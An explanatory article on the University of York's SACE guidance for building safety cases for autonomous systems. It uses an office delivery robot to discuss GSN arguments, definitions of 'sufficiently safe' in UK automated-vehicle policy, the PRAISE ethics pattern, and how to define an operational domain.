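# SACE: Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments

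## Safety cases, autonomous systems and the purpose of SACE

SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) is guidance from the University of York for engineers who must show that an autonomous system is safe enough to use. An autonomous system can make decisions without direct human control. Examples include self-driving cars, insulin pumps that adjust their own infusion rate, and robots that carry parcels around an office. Engineers who follow SACE carry out a series of activities alongside the system's development to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

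The University of York's launch notice, *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022), presented SACE as the first methodology with a detailed process for creating a safety case for autonomous systems. The claim to be first depends on the process being detailed, because Underwriters Laboratories had already issued UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, in 2020. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* that such standards mostly set goals and identify methods only in broad terms.

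### Safety cases

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. The definition ties every safety case to one application in one operating environment. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that helps residents of a retirement home. It may be physically the same machine as one in a factory, but the hazards differ, so a safety case for the factory would not cover the home.

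Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the practice of writing safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Rail, nuclear, aviation, medical and defence organisations now write them, with mixed results. After a Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made related complaints about safety cases in general. She says that people look for evidence to suit a conclusion they have already reached, write the case after the design is finished, and treat it as paperwork.

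Hawkins, who is also the first author of SACE, thinks these are faults of practice, to be fixed by a better process rather than a new notation. SACE is such a process. Its users build the argument while they design the system, so they can still change the design if they find a gap in the argument.

### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams. SACE uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at York in the early 1990s. The current definition of GSN is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community interest company.

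An office delivery robot, which recurs as an example through the SACE document, is simple enough to carry the explanation from here on. It takes small packages around a building where staff and visitors walk about and other robots may be at work. It cannot load or unload itself, so a person does that. A fragment of a safety argument for it might look like this:

- Goal G1: The robot is sufficiently safe to deliver packages in this office building.
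  - Context C1: the description of the building, of what the robot does by itself and of the journeys it makes.
  - Strategy S1: argue over each hazardous scenario in turn.
    - Context C2: the list of hazardous scenarios.
    - Goal G2: The risk that the robot drives into an object on its path is sufficiently mitigated.
      - Solution Sn1: results of obstacle tests.
    - Goal G3: The risk that the robot stops and obstructs a corridor is sufficiently mitigated.
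      - Solution Sn2: results of simulated deliveries.

In GSN, a goal is a claim, drawn as a rectangle. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how smaller claims together support a larger one. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence. Context defines the terms in a claim or strategy and sets its scope. For example, G1 applies only to this building. Authors can also attach an assumption, which they deliberately leave unsupported, or a justification for a choice they made. Arrows with solid heads show support, and arrows with hollow heads show context. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

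By drawing the diagram, its author asserts that if G2 and G3 are true, G1 is also true. Readers can then challenge a specific part of the argument. Suppose the obstacle tests used cardboard boxes, but the building has translucent doors, which a laser range sensor (LiDAR) may fail to detect. The test results are still valid, but the step from them to G2 fails. The 2021 standard uses a dashed arrow for such a challenge and a cross for any element or link that the challenge defeats. SCSC warn that using GSN to present an argument "does not establish the truth of that argument"; it shows readers what the author asserts, so that they can judge it.

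### Argument patterns and assurance claim points

An argument pattern is a template, with blanks to fill in, for safety arguments that share a structure. One SACE pattern contains the goal "Risk of {hazardous scenario} is sufficiently mitigated", followed by a condition about how the system must behave. A solid ball on the arrow above the goal means the author must write one such goal for every hazardous scenario on the list. The robot's G2 and G3 are simplified versions of the resulting goals. A hollow ball marks a branch that a project may leave out, and a diamond marks a choice of branches.

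Leveson's first complaint applies even more strongly to patterns, because each one starts with the conclusion already written. Hawkins replies that stating a claim means setting out to assess whether it holds. That is fair as a point of logic, but much still depends on the temperament of the person completing the pattern. His 2025 method therefore requires authors to look for challenges after every step of the argument.

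An assurance claim point is a small black square on a safety argument diagram that marks where the reasons for believing part of the argument attach. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues introduced the idea in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. They had noticed that people writing safety arguments mixed claims about the system with claims about the quality of their own work, which produced long, rambling documents whose weak spots were easy to miss. They proposed writing two arguments instead. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards, and a separate confidence argument, attached at the assurance claim points, explains why the safety argument should be believed.

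In the robot's safety case, one square could sit between G1 and its strategy, to address whether dealing with every listed scenario makes the robot safe. Another belongs on the link to C2, to address whether the list of hazardous scenarios is complete and correct. A square on the link to Sn1 would call for reasons to trust the tests, which can mislead if testers skip part of the procedure or test a different version of the software from the one that ships. At each square the author has to give grounds for the assertion, identify the remaining doubts, and argue that they are too small to matter.

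Much of what SACE adds to ordinary practice is at these squares. Hawkins and colleagues explain that many of its patterns are confidence arguments about the main products of the safety work, such as the description of the operating environment and the list of hazardous scenarios. Someone who had written a safety case for a forklift truck would recognise the upper part of the robot's argument, but would not be used to showing that the engineers have understood the office well enough.

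### What changes when nobody is at the controls

Autonomous systems such as London's Docklands Light Railway have been in service for some time, and McDermid and colleagues credit such railways with good safety records. The railway's engineers removed most surprises from the environment by using physical barriers to control access to the tracks and a signalling system to control the trains' movement. The office robot has no such protection, and may encounter someone coming round a blind corner, a box left in the corridor or a small child visiting the office.

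York's researchers describe a robot's behaviour in a complex environment with the sense-understand-decide-act model. The robot senses its surroundings, for instance by measuring distances. It understands them by turning the measurements into something more abstract, such as "there is an object on the planned path". It then decides whether to carry on, slow down, go round the object, or stop and wait. Finally it acts, which changes its situation, and the cycle begins again. Understanding can take real computation even when the sensor is simple. For example, a barometer measures air pressure, but to calculate altitude from that reading, a drone must also correct for temperature and for areas of high and low pressure.

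Hawkins and colleagues distinguish understanding from deciding, which matters for the analysis that follows. For example, a system that detects an object has understood something about its surroundings, and it makes a decision when it chooses to slow down. Similarly, a medical device classifies a patient's vital signs as part of understanding, then decides whether to increase the medication. Deciding not to increase it can also do harm by delaying treatment. On their account, a mistaken understanding may contribute to harm, but the decision determines whether the outcome is safe.

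In a conventional system, a person makes the difficult decisions. Designers of a hospital trolley need not foresee a ladder across the corridor, because the porter pushing the trolley will see it and decide what to do. People can take a loosely stated goal, such as driving from York to London, and fill in the details on the way. If there is no porter, the engineers must build that judgement into the machine beforehand, for situations they may never have imagined. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for a more systematic and explicit study of the operating environment than is usual for human-controlled systems.

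McDermid and colleagues consider the most fundamental difficulty to be that an autonomous system makes decisions without the understanding of context that people acquire as they grow up. Machine learning adds another difficulty because developers train the system on examples instead of defining its objective directly, so they have no full specification to check it against.

SACE also applies where a person watches the system and steps in when necessary, provided that the developers state who is responsible for what. Having a person ready to step in does not automatically lower the risk. McDermid and colleagues suggest that cars with shared control may be more dangerous than fully autonomous ones, because people supervise automation badly and handovers are hard.

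### Versions, stages and artefacts

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* was first issued on 29 July 2022. Richard Hawkins, Matt Osborne, Mike Parsons, Mark Nicholson, John McDermid and Ibrahim Habli wrote it for York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, and reviewers from Bosch, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, NHS Digital and elsewhere commented on a draft. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy issued Version 1.1 on 27 July 2026, with Rob Alexander as an additional author. This version revises the eighth stage, on verification, and makes a few minor changes elsewhere. It still refers readers to a 2022 edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives for autonomous systems, although the club published *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* in 2024.

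The process has eight stages and 31 activities. Each stage ends when the engineers fill in an argument pattern with what they have produced. SACE calls these products artefacts and labels each with a single or double letter.

In the table, the operational domain model describes the conditions for which engineers must show that the system is safe. The safe operating concept states how the whole system must behave to be sufficiently safe. A tier is one level in the breakdown of the system into parts, with the whole system at tier 0. A minimum risk strategy is the behaviour meant to keep risk as low as possible once the system has left its operational domain.

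| Stage | Activities | Artefacts | Pattern → finished argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context assurance | 1–4 | A system concept; B operational domain model; C its validation report; D autonomous capabilities; E operating scenarios; F their validation report | G → H |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios identification | 5–9 | WW decision analysis; XX hazardous scenarios; YY their validation report | I → J |
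| 3. Safe operating concept assurance | 10–12 | K definition of "sufficiently safe"; L safe operating concept; M its justification | N → O |
| 4. Safety requirements assurance | 13–15 | P requirements from the previous tier; Q requirements for this tier; R their justification | S → T |
| 5. Design assurance | 16–18 | V development log; W design for this tier; X design process; Y design justification; Z design review | U → AA |
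| 6. Hazardous failures management | 19–21 | BB safety analysis; additions to Q and Y | DD → EE |
| 7. Out of context operation assurance | 22–27 | FF features of the environment outside the domain; GG analysis of operation there; HH interpretation of the boundary; II boundary assessment; JJ transition model; KK transition assessment; LL risks that stakeholders accept; MM minimum risk strategy; NN its justification; OO its verification report | PP → QQ |
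| 8. Verification assurance | 28–31 | RR verification strategy; ZZ verification plan; SS log; TT results | UU → VV |

The letters do not follow the order of work, and there is no CC. The text of Activity 25 swaps MM and NN; the table follows the list at the start of that stage. Engineers repeat stages 4 to 6 for every tier of the design, and they may have to return to the beginning after a late discovery. For example, if design work on the robot reveals an unlisted hazard, they reopen stage 2 and then everything that depended on it.

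### The limits of the guidance

Hawkins and colleagues assume that a project already has a system safety process, which SACE supplements. They do not prescribe a particular process, but it must identify safety requirements at several levels of the design, preserve their intent and traceability from one level to the next, and allocate them to components. It must also check at each level of integration that the system meets them, and look throughout for common cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once. These expectations follow established practice such as ARP 4754A, a recommended practice for developing civil aircraft. The existing process also handles hazards unrelated to autonomy, such as an electrical fault in a robot's charger.

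The guidance starts from a concept for the system and goes down to requirements for subsystems. Other guidance covers how to specify and build individual components, such as York's AMLAS for machine-learned components. The lower limit is not entirely clear, since the text on stage 4 follows requirements down to parts such as cameras.

SACE covers only work before deployment. Its users should think ahead to operation and maintenance, but it does not cover the safety work done in those phases. This gap is common. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, observe that much safety case guidance concentrates on design time, and they propose adding a mark to the diagram to connect the design argument to a separate argument about operation. SACE also deals with one autonomous system at a time. It covers the office robot's encounters with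 other robots, but not the extra problems of a fleet that works together.

Finally, SACE excludes law and ethics, which bear on the first claim in the robot's argument. "Sufficiently safe" has no meaning until someone decides how much risk to office workers is tolerable, and SACE takes that decision as an input.

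## The top-level claim and the meaning of "sufficiently safe"

A SACE safety case starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Engineers support that claim with smaller ones. Hawkins and colleagues arrange these in the general form below, and they expect a real safety case to add detail.

- G0: The system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.
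  - G1: The system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context.
    - G3: The engineers have sufficiently mitigated every hazardous scenario associated with the system's operation.
      - G4: The system satisfies its safe operating concept.
  - G7: The system remains sufficiently safe outside its defined operating context.

These labels come from the SACE document and do not match those in the small robot argument above.

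The operating context consists of the conditions in which the system works, what it does by itself, and the sequences of events it may go through. The office robot is always either inside or outside this context, so G1 and G7 together cover everything it does. G7 applies outside the context, such as when a technician takes over by remote control or when the robot rolls through an open door into the car park by mistake.

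To support G1, the engineers argue that they have dealt with every hazardous scenario (G3). A hazardous scenario combines what the robot is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision that could lead to harm. To support G3, they argue that the robot behaves as its safe operating concept requires (G4). G4 supports G3 only if this behaviour mitigates the hazards, and the pattern includes an explicit justification that it does. The evidence for G4 comes from an argument that the engineers repeat at each level of the design.

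### Where the argument can fail

Four context items in this structure have assurance claim points. The table gives an example of how each could be wrong in the robot's safety case.

| Item | What the confidence argument must show | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "sufficiently safe" | The definition is acceptable | The robot stays within its risk limit, but the limit allows more injuries than staff would tolerate. G0, G1 and G7 are true only in a sense that nobody cares about. |
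| Operating context | The description completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation | The description omits the translucent doors. G1 is true of the building on paper and false of the real one. |
| List of hazardous scenarios | The list is complete and correct | Nobody thought of a child sitting on the floor. G4 is true, but G3 is false. |
| Safe operating concept | The required behaviour sufficiently mitigates every scenario on the list | The robot obeys a rule to stop for obstacles, and stops across a fire exit. G4 is true, but it no longer supports G3. |

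In each case, the robot may work as its engineers intended. Testing it against its requirements would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the requirements or in the documents they are based on.

If G4 is false, the engineers wrote the right requirements but the robot does not meet them, perhaps because its wheels slip on a wet floor. If G7 is false, the robot may be safe in the corridors but still hurt someone in the car park.

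The step from G3 to G1 deserves more attention than SACE gives it. Suppose the engineers list 200 scenarios and reduce the chance of injury from each to one in 10,000 per year. Each risk may look tolerable alone, but together they come to about one injury every 50 years for each robot, or two a year across 100 similar robots. The definition of "sufficiently mitigated" therefore needs to account for the total risk. Because G1 covers the robot's overall safety, that total must include the hazards that SACE leaves to the existing safety process. SACE has no pattern for showing that the combined risk is acceptable.

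### A claim about the whole operational life

G0 is a claim about the future, but SACE covers only work done before deployment. Three years after the robot enters service, the building may have new glass partitions, and the robot may have an ageing sensor or different software. Staff may have learned that it always gives way and started stepping out in front of it without looking. The original evidence would still accurately describe the robot on its first day, but it may no longer support G0.

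G7 covers some of these changes. New partitions may put the robot outside its operating context, and it should then respond safely, provided something or someone recognises the change. A worn sensor or an unforeseen hazard is harder to handle this way, because the robot is still in the same building doing the same job.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same whole-life claim for AI systems in general. It adds that a safety case should be "living", with engineers revising it as they learn how the system performs in use. This supplies a premise that SACE lacks, namely that someone will keep checking the assumptions behind the safety case and will restrict or withdraw the system if those assumptions stop being true. The premise would fit naturally in the separate argument about operation that Fenn and colleagues propose.

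SACE alone can therefore support only a narrower claim than G0, namely that the system is sufficiently safe when it enters service and will remain so while the stated assumptions hold. Supporting G0 as written also requires evidence about who will monitor the system, what they will measure and when they will intervene.

### Candidate definitions

SACE's users must supply their own definition of "sufficiently safe". SACE's diagram includes a place for an argument that the definition is acceptable, but SACE provides no pattern for that argument. SACE explains that the term is hard to define because people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from a conventional one, so a direct comparison may mislead. Weighing autonomy's new risks against its benefits also raises ethical and legal questions.

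Most of the public debate has been about cars. In a joint report of January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission described their consultation on three possible standards. A self-driving vehicle might have to be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an at-fault accident; or
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

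The Commissions ranked these from most to least demanding. Of the 89 respondents, 24 supported the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver, and only five the driver without at-fault accidents. The other 38 suggested variations or different approaches. Hawkins and colleagues describe the exercise as seeking the views of the general public, but most of the responses that the report quotes came from organisations such as vehicle developers, insurers and road safety groups, so it is weak evidence of what the public would accept.

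The case for using the average driver as the standard is that even a small improvement saves lives. Several developers warned that a high initial standard would delay the technology and cause needless casualties. However, the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or disqualified. The Law Commissions point out that society treats the worst of this driving as a crime. England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving between 2009 and 2018. A standard based on the average would permit a machine to occasionally cause the kind of collision that sends people to prison, and regulators would count these collisions as an acceptable part of the scheme.

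Supporters of the at-fault standard thought it would be easier to measure. But fault is a legal idea and does not always match danger. If a car brakes hard for a cyclist who is not there, it may cause a rear-end collision, and the driver behind would often get the blame. A manufacturer could therefore meet the standard even if other people often hit its vehicles.

A competent and careful driver causes very few accidents, so this is a much higher standard than the average. It is also vague, and some respondents tried to make it more exact. Cycling UK, for example, proposed that a vehicle should never drive in a way that would lose a person points in a driving test. The research organisation Thatcham wanted a comparison with a competent person in a car with the most advanced driver assistance available.

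Hawkins and colleagues also mention judging the vehicle in specific scenarios instead of by its average performance, which they see as a way to distribute risk more fairly. For example, if human drivers in a town injured 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists each year, and self-driving cars injured 20 and 50, total injuries would fall by 30%, but people outside the cars would be in more danger. The change would still meet a standard based on total injuries. This concern is realistic. In its response to the Law Commissions, Transport for London reported that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or suffered serious injuries in London in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants.

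Judging by scenario also fits the structure of SACE best, because engineers have to show that they have sufficiently mitigated each scenario on their list. They could not work out from an overall accident rate how much risk to allow at a roundabout and how much at a pedestrian crossing. However, someone must set many limits instead of one and still check the total risk.

The Law Commissions did not choose among the candidates. They concluded that whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a political question for ministers, and recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport publish a measurable standard. They expected the standard to be useful mainly after deployment. They cited a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that it caused 20% fewer deaths than the average US rate. No developer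 could drive that far before approval, so an engineer who chose this definition could not prove G0 in advance by counting deaths.

### The standard in British law

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 partly settled the matter for Great Britain. It requires the Secretary of State to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Secretary of State must pay particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must report every year on the performance of the whole self-driving fleet.

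On 17 June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft statement for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Act would allow a higher standard, but the draft sets the minimum at the level of careful and competent human drivers. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard measurably, and that setting one could delay vehicles that would make the roads safer. It also wants to match a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which uses the same comparison and would require manufacturers to submit a structured safety case. The department expects the regulation, if adopted, to come into force in early 2027.

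The draft has ten principles. Vehicles should:

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code;
2. maintain control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design; and
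10. suit the territory where they operate.

The explanation of the sixth principle rules out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which addresses the problem in the imaginary town. The tenth requires any comparison with human drivers to use representative British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

None of the principles contains a number. The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers, but rejected it because early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Collision rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems with their data. The draft therefore describes behaviour that assessors can check before authorisation.

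The department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. This is the weakest step in its case. When a person passes a driving test, the examiner can reasonably assume that they also understand many things the test did not cover, such as why a ball rolling into the road may mean that a child is following it. A machine could perform just as well in the test without that understanding. As evidence about outcomes, the department cites research by Waymo, a US operator of driverless taxis, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The department notes that one company's results in another country may not apply to other companies in Britain.

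As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published a final version of the statement. Responses to the draft were due by 9 September 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS. The transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The full regulatory framework is expected in late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

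A car manufacturer could use the draft as a starting point for SACE's definition of "sufficiently safe", but would have to turn phrases such as "safe margins" into measurable limits. The draft also does not cover the part of G7 that concerns a vehicle handing control back to a person, which the department intends to regulate separately. The annual report on the fleet would help support the whole-life claim, but the manufacturer would still have to monitor its own vehicles.

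SACE's July 2026 revision still cites the inconclusive consultation reported in 2022, and its discussion of the definition does not cover the Act or the draft statement. Both apply only to road vehicles in any case. No statute sets a "careful and competent" human standard for the office robot, and developers of insulin pumps would need a medical standard.

### PRAISE and the BIG Argument

Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to separate work at York for the ethical questions that SACE leaves out. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) presents a pattern called PRAISE. Its top claim is that the use of a system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and context, meaning that the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The test does not require everyone to agree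 in practice, because someone might object without reasonable grounds.

PRAISE uses four principles from medical ethics, supported by transparency: do good, avoid unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and distribute benefits and burdens justly. Users of PRAISE first record who gains from the system, who bears the remaining risks and whose autonomy it constrains. They then consider these benefits, risks and constraints together in the argument about justice, which Porter and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary driverless taxi service.

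The users begin by looking for unacceptable combinations of roles. No group should bear risk without benefit, and a group that benefits only slightly should get something more in compensation. Pedestrians might gain from safer streets or cleaner air, for example, and taxi drivers who lose work might receive retraining. If the users cannot remove such a combination, Porter and colleagues assume deployment would be unacceptable. The users next check that the service does not entrench existing inequalities, perhaps by being inaccessible to disabled passengers.

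Finally, a team of specialists and the affected people, or their representatives, discuss what remains. They use reflective equilibrium, a method most closely associated with the philosopher John Rawls. They go back and forth between ethical principles, technical, legal or financial facts, and their judgements about particular concerns, and propose changes until they can all endorse the result without unpalatable compromises. In the taxi example, residents might agree to the service if the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders it when air quality falls below an agreed threshold.

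This process can rule out some systems, but it does not define how much risk is tolerable. Porter and colleagues give no threshold for physical harm, and they leave thresholds for non-physical harms, such as anxiety or loss of privacy, to later research. In their pattern, the argument about justice starts from risks already considered "tolerable" because of earlier work to manage hazards. For physical hazards, that earlier work is largely safety engineering, but engineers using SACE expect the ethical work to define tolerable risk. Unless someone sets a provisional limit, the engineers and the people doing the ethical work could each wait for the other to define it.

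The rule about roles also produces an awkward result for the office robot. A visitor who walks past it runs a very small risk of injury and may gain nothing from its deliveries, yet the rule, read strictly, would require the building's owner to benefit or compensate that visitor. Porter and colleagues accept that people may impose some small risks on others, such as by driving carefully to the shops, but they do not say when a risk is small enough to ignore under this rule. The discussion may also end without agreement. Informed people disagreed widely in the 89 responses to the Law Commissions, although they did not meet to work out a compromise.

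*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., March 2025) sets out how York's methods should fit together in a "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument. PRAISE is at the top, supported by one or more system safety arguments based on SACE, with arguments about the AI models inside those systems below. This improves on SACE alone because it places decisions about acceptable risk in the argument about justice, where people can weigh the risks against benefits and other values.

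Habli and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. They describe one possible approach from work on a robot that helps people dress at home. Its developers consult specialists and users to produce rules that respect social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Such rules can address a conflict between a user's privacy and a support team's need to see what is happening. They govern the robot's behaviour but do not set a limit on the risk of injury.

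At least one of the paper's numerical limits is simply based on current practice, much like the comparison with human drivers. In an example about a satellite that detects wildfires, the system must produce no more false alerts than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The paper has no example in which affected people agree on an acceptable level of risk and engineers then use it to support G0.

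PRAISE and the BIG Argument therefore offer a procedure for reaching a definition and a few conditions that any acceptable outcome must meet, but not a usable threshold. For the office robot, the building's owner might propose that it injure no more people per thousand deliveries than porters with trolleys do, and that visitors face no greater risk than before. Staff and visitors' representatives could use PRAISE to challenge that proposal. Someone would still have to find out how often porters injure people and decide whether matching that rate is good enough.

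## Defining the operating context

In a SACE safety case, engineers claim that the office robot is safe inside its operating context, so they have to define that context in writing. Hawkins and colleagues make this the first stage of the process. The stage produces a description of the robot's autonomous capability, an operational domain model (ODM) and a set of operating scenarios. Engineers later use these documents to work out the hazards and the required behaviour, so anything missing from the documents will probably be missing from that work too.

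### Capability, domain and scenario

The autonomous capability is what the system does by itself and how responsibility is divided between the system and any people involved. It is often narrower than everything the machine can do. For example, a car may drive itself only in traffic jams. Engineers derive the capability from a concept document agreed with stakeholders, such as a set of use cases.

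The ODM describes the conditions in which engineers can show that the system is acceptably safe while using that capability. It makes explicit their assumptions about where, when and in what circumstances the system will work. For the robot, it would cover the floors, walls, doors and lighting, and the people and other robots it may meet.

An operating scenario is a set of actions and events that the system may go through in a defined situation. A full description covers the system, its activities or goals, the fixed parts of its surroundings, and the parts that move or change.

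Engineers often distinguish scenes from scenarios. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings, the people and machines in them, and the relationships among them, such as a robot in a corridor that staff also use. A scenario connects several scenes through actions and events, such as the robot and a member of staff approaching a right-angled corner from opposite directions. One scene can lead to many scenarios, so engineers who have considered every kind of scene have not considered every scenario. For example, someone standing two metres ahead of the robot and reading a phone might stay put, step aside or walk backwards into its path.

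The three parts of the operating context constrain one another. Suppose the building's owner wants the robot to deliver to other floors, and the engineers add "uses the lift by itself" to the capability. The ODM must then describe the lift, including how long its doors stay open and how wide the gap is at the threshold. The engineers must also add scenarios, such as a wheelchair user waiting to enter as the robot comes out. If they cannot make that encounter safe, they could narrow the capability, so that a porter moves the robot between floors, or narrow the ODM to a goods lift that passengers do not use. Under SACE, engineers define the capability first but are expected to revise all three parts as they learn more.

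### The ODM and the operational design domain

Car engineers use the term operational design domain (ODD), which Hawkins and colleagues treat as the automotive name for the ODM. The usual source is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, from the engineering association SAE International. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is a technically equivalent international version. By October 2025, ISO/SAE had marked it for revision.

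An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from BSI, the British national standards body, quotes this definition from the 2018 edition of J3016. The 2021 edition keeps the same wording.

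This definition depends on the designer's intention, whereas SACE's depends on evidence. A manufacturer that designed a car to drive in snow could include snow in the ODD without evidence that the car is safe in it, but would need that evidence to include snow in a finished ODM. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) falls between the two. It repeats the phrase about being designed to function, but elsewhere describes the ODD as the conditions in which the system is designed to operate safely.

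In SACE, engineers write the ODM before they have demonstrated anything, so the first version can only be a proposal that the rest of the safety case must justify. According to the University of York's online guidance, developers may have to restrict the defined conditions further if they cannot provide enough assurance within them.

ISO 34503 also distinguishes between the target operational domain and the current operational domain, which SACE mostly does not. The target domain is the set of real conditions where the vehicle is intended to be used, and the current domain is the set of conditions around it at a given moment. For a car designed for dry roads, the target domain might be the conditions in Manchester, and the current domain might include heavy rain. ISO 34503 is inconsistent about whether the target domain is usually larger or smaller than the ODD, but it is clear that the developer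 needs extra measures to reduce the risk if the target domain is larger. The car must also compare its current conditions with the ODD so that it can respond before it leaves the ODD.

The office robot needs the same comparison with its target domain. Its engineers could write a flawless ODM for a building with solid walls and then sell the robot to a firm whose building has glass walls. SACE requires a check that the ODM covers all the relevant features of the operating domain, but it would be clearer if it also required a check against each actual building.

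### Scenarios that nobody identified

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the completeness problem with a diagram of overlapping sets. The outer area contains every scenario that could happen in the real world. Inside it, one region contains the known scenarios and another contains the scenarios within the scope of the ODM. Their overlap contains the identified scenarios that engineers need to assess. The rest of the ODM region, coloured red, contains scenarios that could happen within the stated conditions but that nobody identified, so engineers have not assessed them or designed any specific protection against them.

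If D is the set of scenarios inside the ODM and K is the set of scenarios the engineers know about, the red region is D \ K, the scenarios inside the ODM that the engineers don't know about. They can shrink it by learning about more scenarios or by narrowing the ODM.

Narrowing the ODM changes the claims made in the safety case, but the system may still encounter the excluded situations. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from the automotive standards association ASAM, states that the types of scenario a vehicle may encounter depend on its defined ODD. This is true only if something keeps the vehicle within that domain. A developer can exclude pedestrians from a motorway system's ODD, but a driver whose car has broken down may still walk along the carriageway. Locking the door to the car park does more to keep the robot out than excluding the car park from the ODM. Without the lock, the exclusion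 only moves the scenario to the part of the safety case about operation outside the defined context.

SACE's diagram resembles one in ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. The standard covers hazards that can arise when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor performs poorly in fog or a driver misunderstands a feature. It divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to find unknown hazardous scenarios, make known hazardous ones safe, and show that the remaining risk in both areas is acceptable.

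The table applies both schemes to the robot on the day it enters service. The engineers could fill in the rows on unidentified scenarios only in hindsight.

| Scenario | SACE's diagram | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor walks towards the robot in a wide, bright corridor | Inside the ODM, identified | Known, not hazardous |
| The robot and a member of staff meet at a blind corner | Inside the ODM, identified | Known, hazardous |
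| A visitor greets the robot aloud as it passes | Inside the ODM, unidentified | Unknown, not hazardous |
| A child sits on the floor, below the sensors' field of view | Inside the ODM, unidentified | Unknown, hazardous |
| The robot rolls through an open door into the car park | Outside the ODM, identified | Known, hazardous |

SACE's red region includes the harmless greeting as well as the child, which is reasonable in the first stage because engineers cannot judge whether a scenario is hazardous until they have identified it. However, Hawkins and colleagues want confidence that the red region is "as small as possible", and the number of scenarios is a poor measure of its size. One unidentified scenario that could injure a child every month matters more than a thousand unidentified greetings. The categories in ISO 21448 make it clearer that engineers need to reduce the risk from unidentified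 scenarios, not just their number.

"Known" is also ambiguous. The robot's engineers may not have thought of glass doors, but another company's engineers may have learned about them from a collision last year. The scenario is then known to somebody, but this safety case doesn't cover it. Reviewing incident reports from similar machines is therefore one of the easier ways to reduce the red region.

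Because some uncertainty about the operating context will remain, SACE asks designers to make systems resilient, meaning they can adapt safely to events nobody planned for.

### How much detail to include

Engineers can miss a scenario even when the ODM mentions everything in it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office ODM that lists "walls" and "doors" but not what they are made of. A laser sensor may not detect translucent ones, so the ODM should specify the material as well. Similarly, an ODM for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area should list children and adults separately, not just as "people", because they differ in ways that affect safety. For example, a child is shorter and may be more likely to run after a ball.

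The right level of detail depends partly on the design. The translucency of glass matters for a robot that uses lasers, but its fragility might matter for one that uses a touch-sensitive bumper. If the manufacturer replaces the laser sensor with a camera, the engineers should consider lighting and reflections more carefully. They first write the ODM before they have settled these design choices, so they have to check it again when the design changes.

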